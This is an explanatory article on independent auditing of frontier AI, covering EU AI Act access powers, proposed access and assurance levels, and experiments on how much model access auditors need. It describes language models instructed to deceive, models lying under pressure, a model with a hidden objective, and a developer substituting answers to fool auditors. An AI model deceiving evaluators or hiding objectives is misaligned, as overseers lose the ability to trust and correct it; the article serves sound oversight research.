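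Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model to determine whether the developer is complying, if the developer's documents do not settle this, or to investigate a serious EU-wide risk. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

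The Commission's power to demand access under Article 92 would prevent a developer from declining further tests after a result it dislikes. But if the Commission used an API, the developer would still hold the model and could see the questions as they arrived. Article 92 does not require a developer to deposit a copy of the model with anyone. The Commission could perhaps appoint a university as its expert and ask for access through a hardware enclave on the university's machines. Academics with their own questions would not benefit directly, because only the Commission can demand access.

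The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would also require frontier developers to undergo audits, according to Goyal and colleagues. Unless the law or a regulator specifies where an audit takes place, developers would presumably choose their own premises.

### Levels of access and levels of trust

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define how much access that means in practice. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access, which they believe match the code's phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative".

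| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | A minor update or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

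Their scheme treats time separately, with levels ranging from no access before release to more than 20 working days. More time lets evaluators design their own tests and repeat them, but it also occupies the developer's staff and can delay a release. METR's inquiry shows why it helps to separate access, information and time. The team had six days and a lot of information about what the main model had done, but no access to the model itself, so no single level describes the inquiry.

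A host could give evaluators access to the model and time to test it. The developer would still have to supply much of the information evaluators need to judge whether their results make sense, including internal test results and training data.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions. At AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues consider the peak of current practice, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company provides. At AAL-2, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine more of the organisation. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet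 feasible.

They want auditors to examine the whole company because harm can arise even from a model that is never released to the public. OpenAI's unreleased prototype confirmed this six months later. This is also the best argument for using embedded evaluators rather than a host. A host with its own copy of the model would not have to assume that the developer ran the right model on the right questions, but it would learn nothing from the copy about security, staff warnings or internal use.

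Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read secret material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or that an AI system could summarise what people may not see. The first option is in effect a clean room at the developer. It works for documents, but outsiders would have to go back to the same company to repeat the review later.

The paper also recommends that auditors disclose financial ties, wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and attach conditions to their findings so that the findings lapse when the system changes. It says developers should not be able to shop around for a lenient auditor. Several of the paper's contributors work for AVERI, METR, Apollo and Transluce, which all do this kind of work and would gain from more of it, so it would be good to have independent evidence of how much deep access improves an audit.

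### An experiment on how much access an audit needs

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published experiments that simulated an auditor as a small neural network, which they call a probe. The probe receives some information from a model and has to produce a verdict. They varied how deep the probe's access to the model went, how many queries it could use, and how large it was, with size standing in for computing power. They tested many combinations to find when more of one made up for less of another.

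They set the probe three tasks.

| | Estimating unfairness | Detecting manipulated answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models under audit | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Size of probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
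| What helped most | Data and computing power | Access | Access to one internal layer |

The first task resembles an audit of Marlow Credit. The probe estimates the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

If Marlow's model gave applicants from rich districts an average score of 0.62 and those from poor districts 0.54, the gap would be 0.08. More access to the model's internals reduced the probe's average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and among probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. These reductions matter because an error of 0.10 would be larger than Marlow's whole gap. The small benefit from internal access makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

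The second task assumes that the developer cheats. When asked about an applicant from a poor district, Marlow might secretly run the model on a similar applicant whom the model would approve, and report that answer. Goyal and colleagues built such substitutions by choosing the nearest input that produced the opposite prediction with similar confidence.

The probe was scored on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means it always rates a false answer as more suspicious than a true one. With only the model's yes or no, it scored about 0.5 however many queries or parameters it had. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the last internal layer added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Together these raise the average to about 0.69, which is better than guessing but would still give an auditor many false alarms or missed substitutions.

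The team also tested whether the probe could tell lies from honest replies in recorded conversations where some language models had followed an instruction to deceive. Access to the layer nearest the output raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to layers, compared with 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer. It scored 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. More data could therefore make up for much of the missing access, but not all of it.

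The probe was much worse at detecting kinds of lies that were not in its training data. With full access and the most data, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models chose a wrong answer under pressure to avoid harm, the scores were 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. More data often made these results worse, perhaps because the probe was fitting the details of one kind of lie.

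### What a host could do with partial access

A host that could offer only partial access would still be useful. For a fairness audit, it could hide all of the model's internals and spend its money on more queries. The probe's failure on the manipulation task shows the risk of running the same audit through the developer's own API, because an auditor who sees only yes-or-no answers cannot tell whether they are genuine.

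If a host ran the model, Marlow could not swap one applicant for another, and the researchers could rule out such swaps without seeing any internals. This follows from how Goyal and colleagues set up the cheating, though they did not test a host. A hardware enclave could give the same protection. Either way, somebody would still have to check that Marlow had supplied the right model.

For lie detection, a host might release activations from one late layer and withhold the rest, or release only the probe's score. But it should not make one late layer the standard for every audit. Results on Mistral's model kept improving as the probe was given deeper layers, and the layer nearest the input improved results on the manipulation task. The right amount of access depends on both the question and the model, so a host would need to be able to negotiate it for each project.

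These results are too narrow to set a legal standard. The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation tasks had only five inputs and a few dozen neurons, and the data were synthetic. Each cheating classifier's false answer came with the genuine internal numbers for the substituted input. A determined developer might forge those numbers too, but the study did not test this. The four language models are far larger, but they are older open-weight models, and their lies came from a benchmark rather than ordinary use.

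The main charts also show the best of 64 attempts at each combination, judged on the test data. A real auditor could not pick out the best attempt this way because they would not know the right answers. But a better probe might do more with the same access, so the scores are not an upper limit.

In the experiment, the auditor could not fine-tune a model, read its weights or search its training data. Goyal and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which one team had the weights and training data of a model with a hidden objective and another had only an API. Only the first team found the objective. The experiment also did not cover documents, logs or interviews, which gave METR nearly all its evidence about the attack on Hugging Face.
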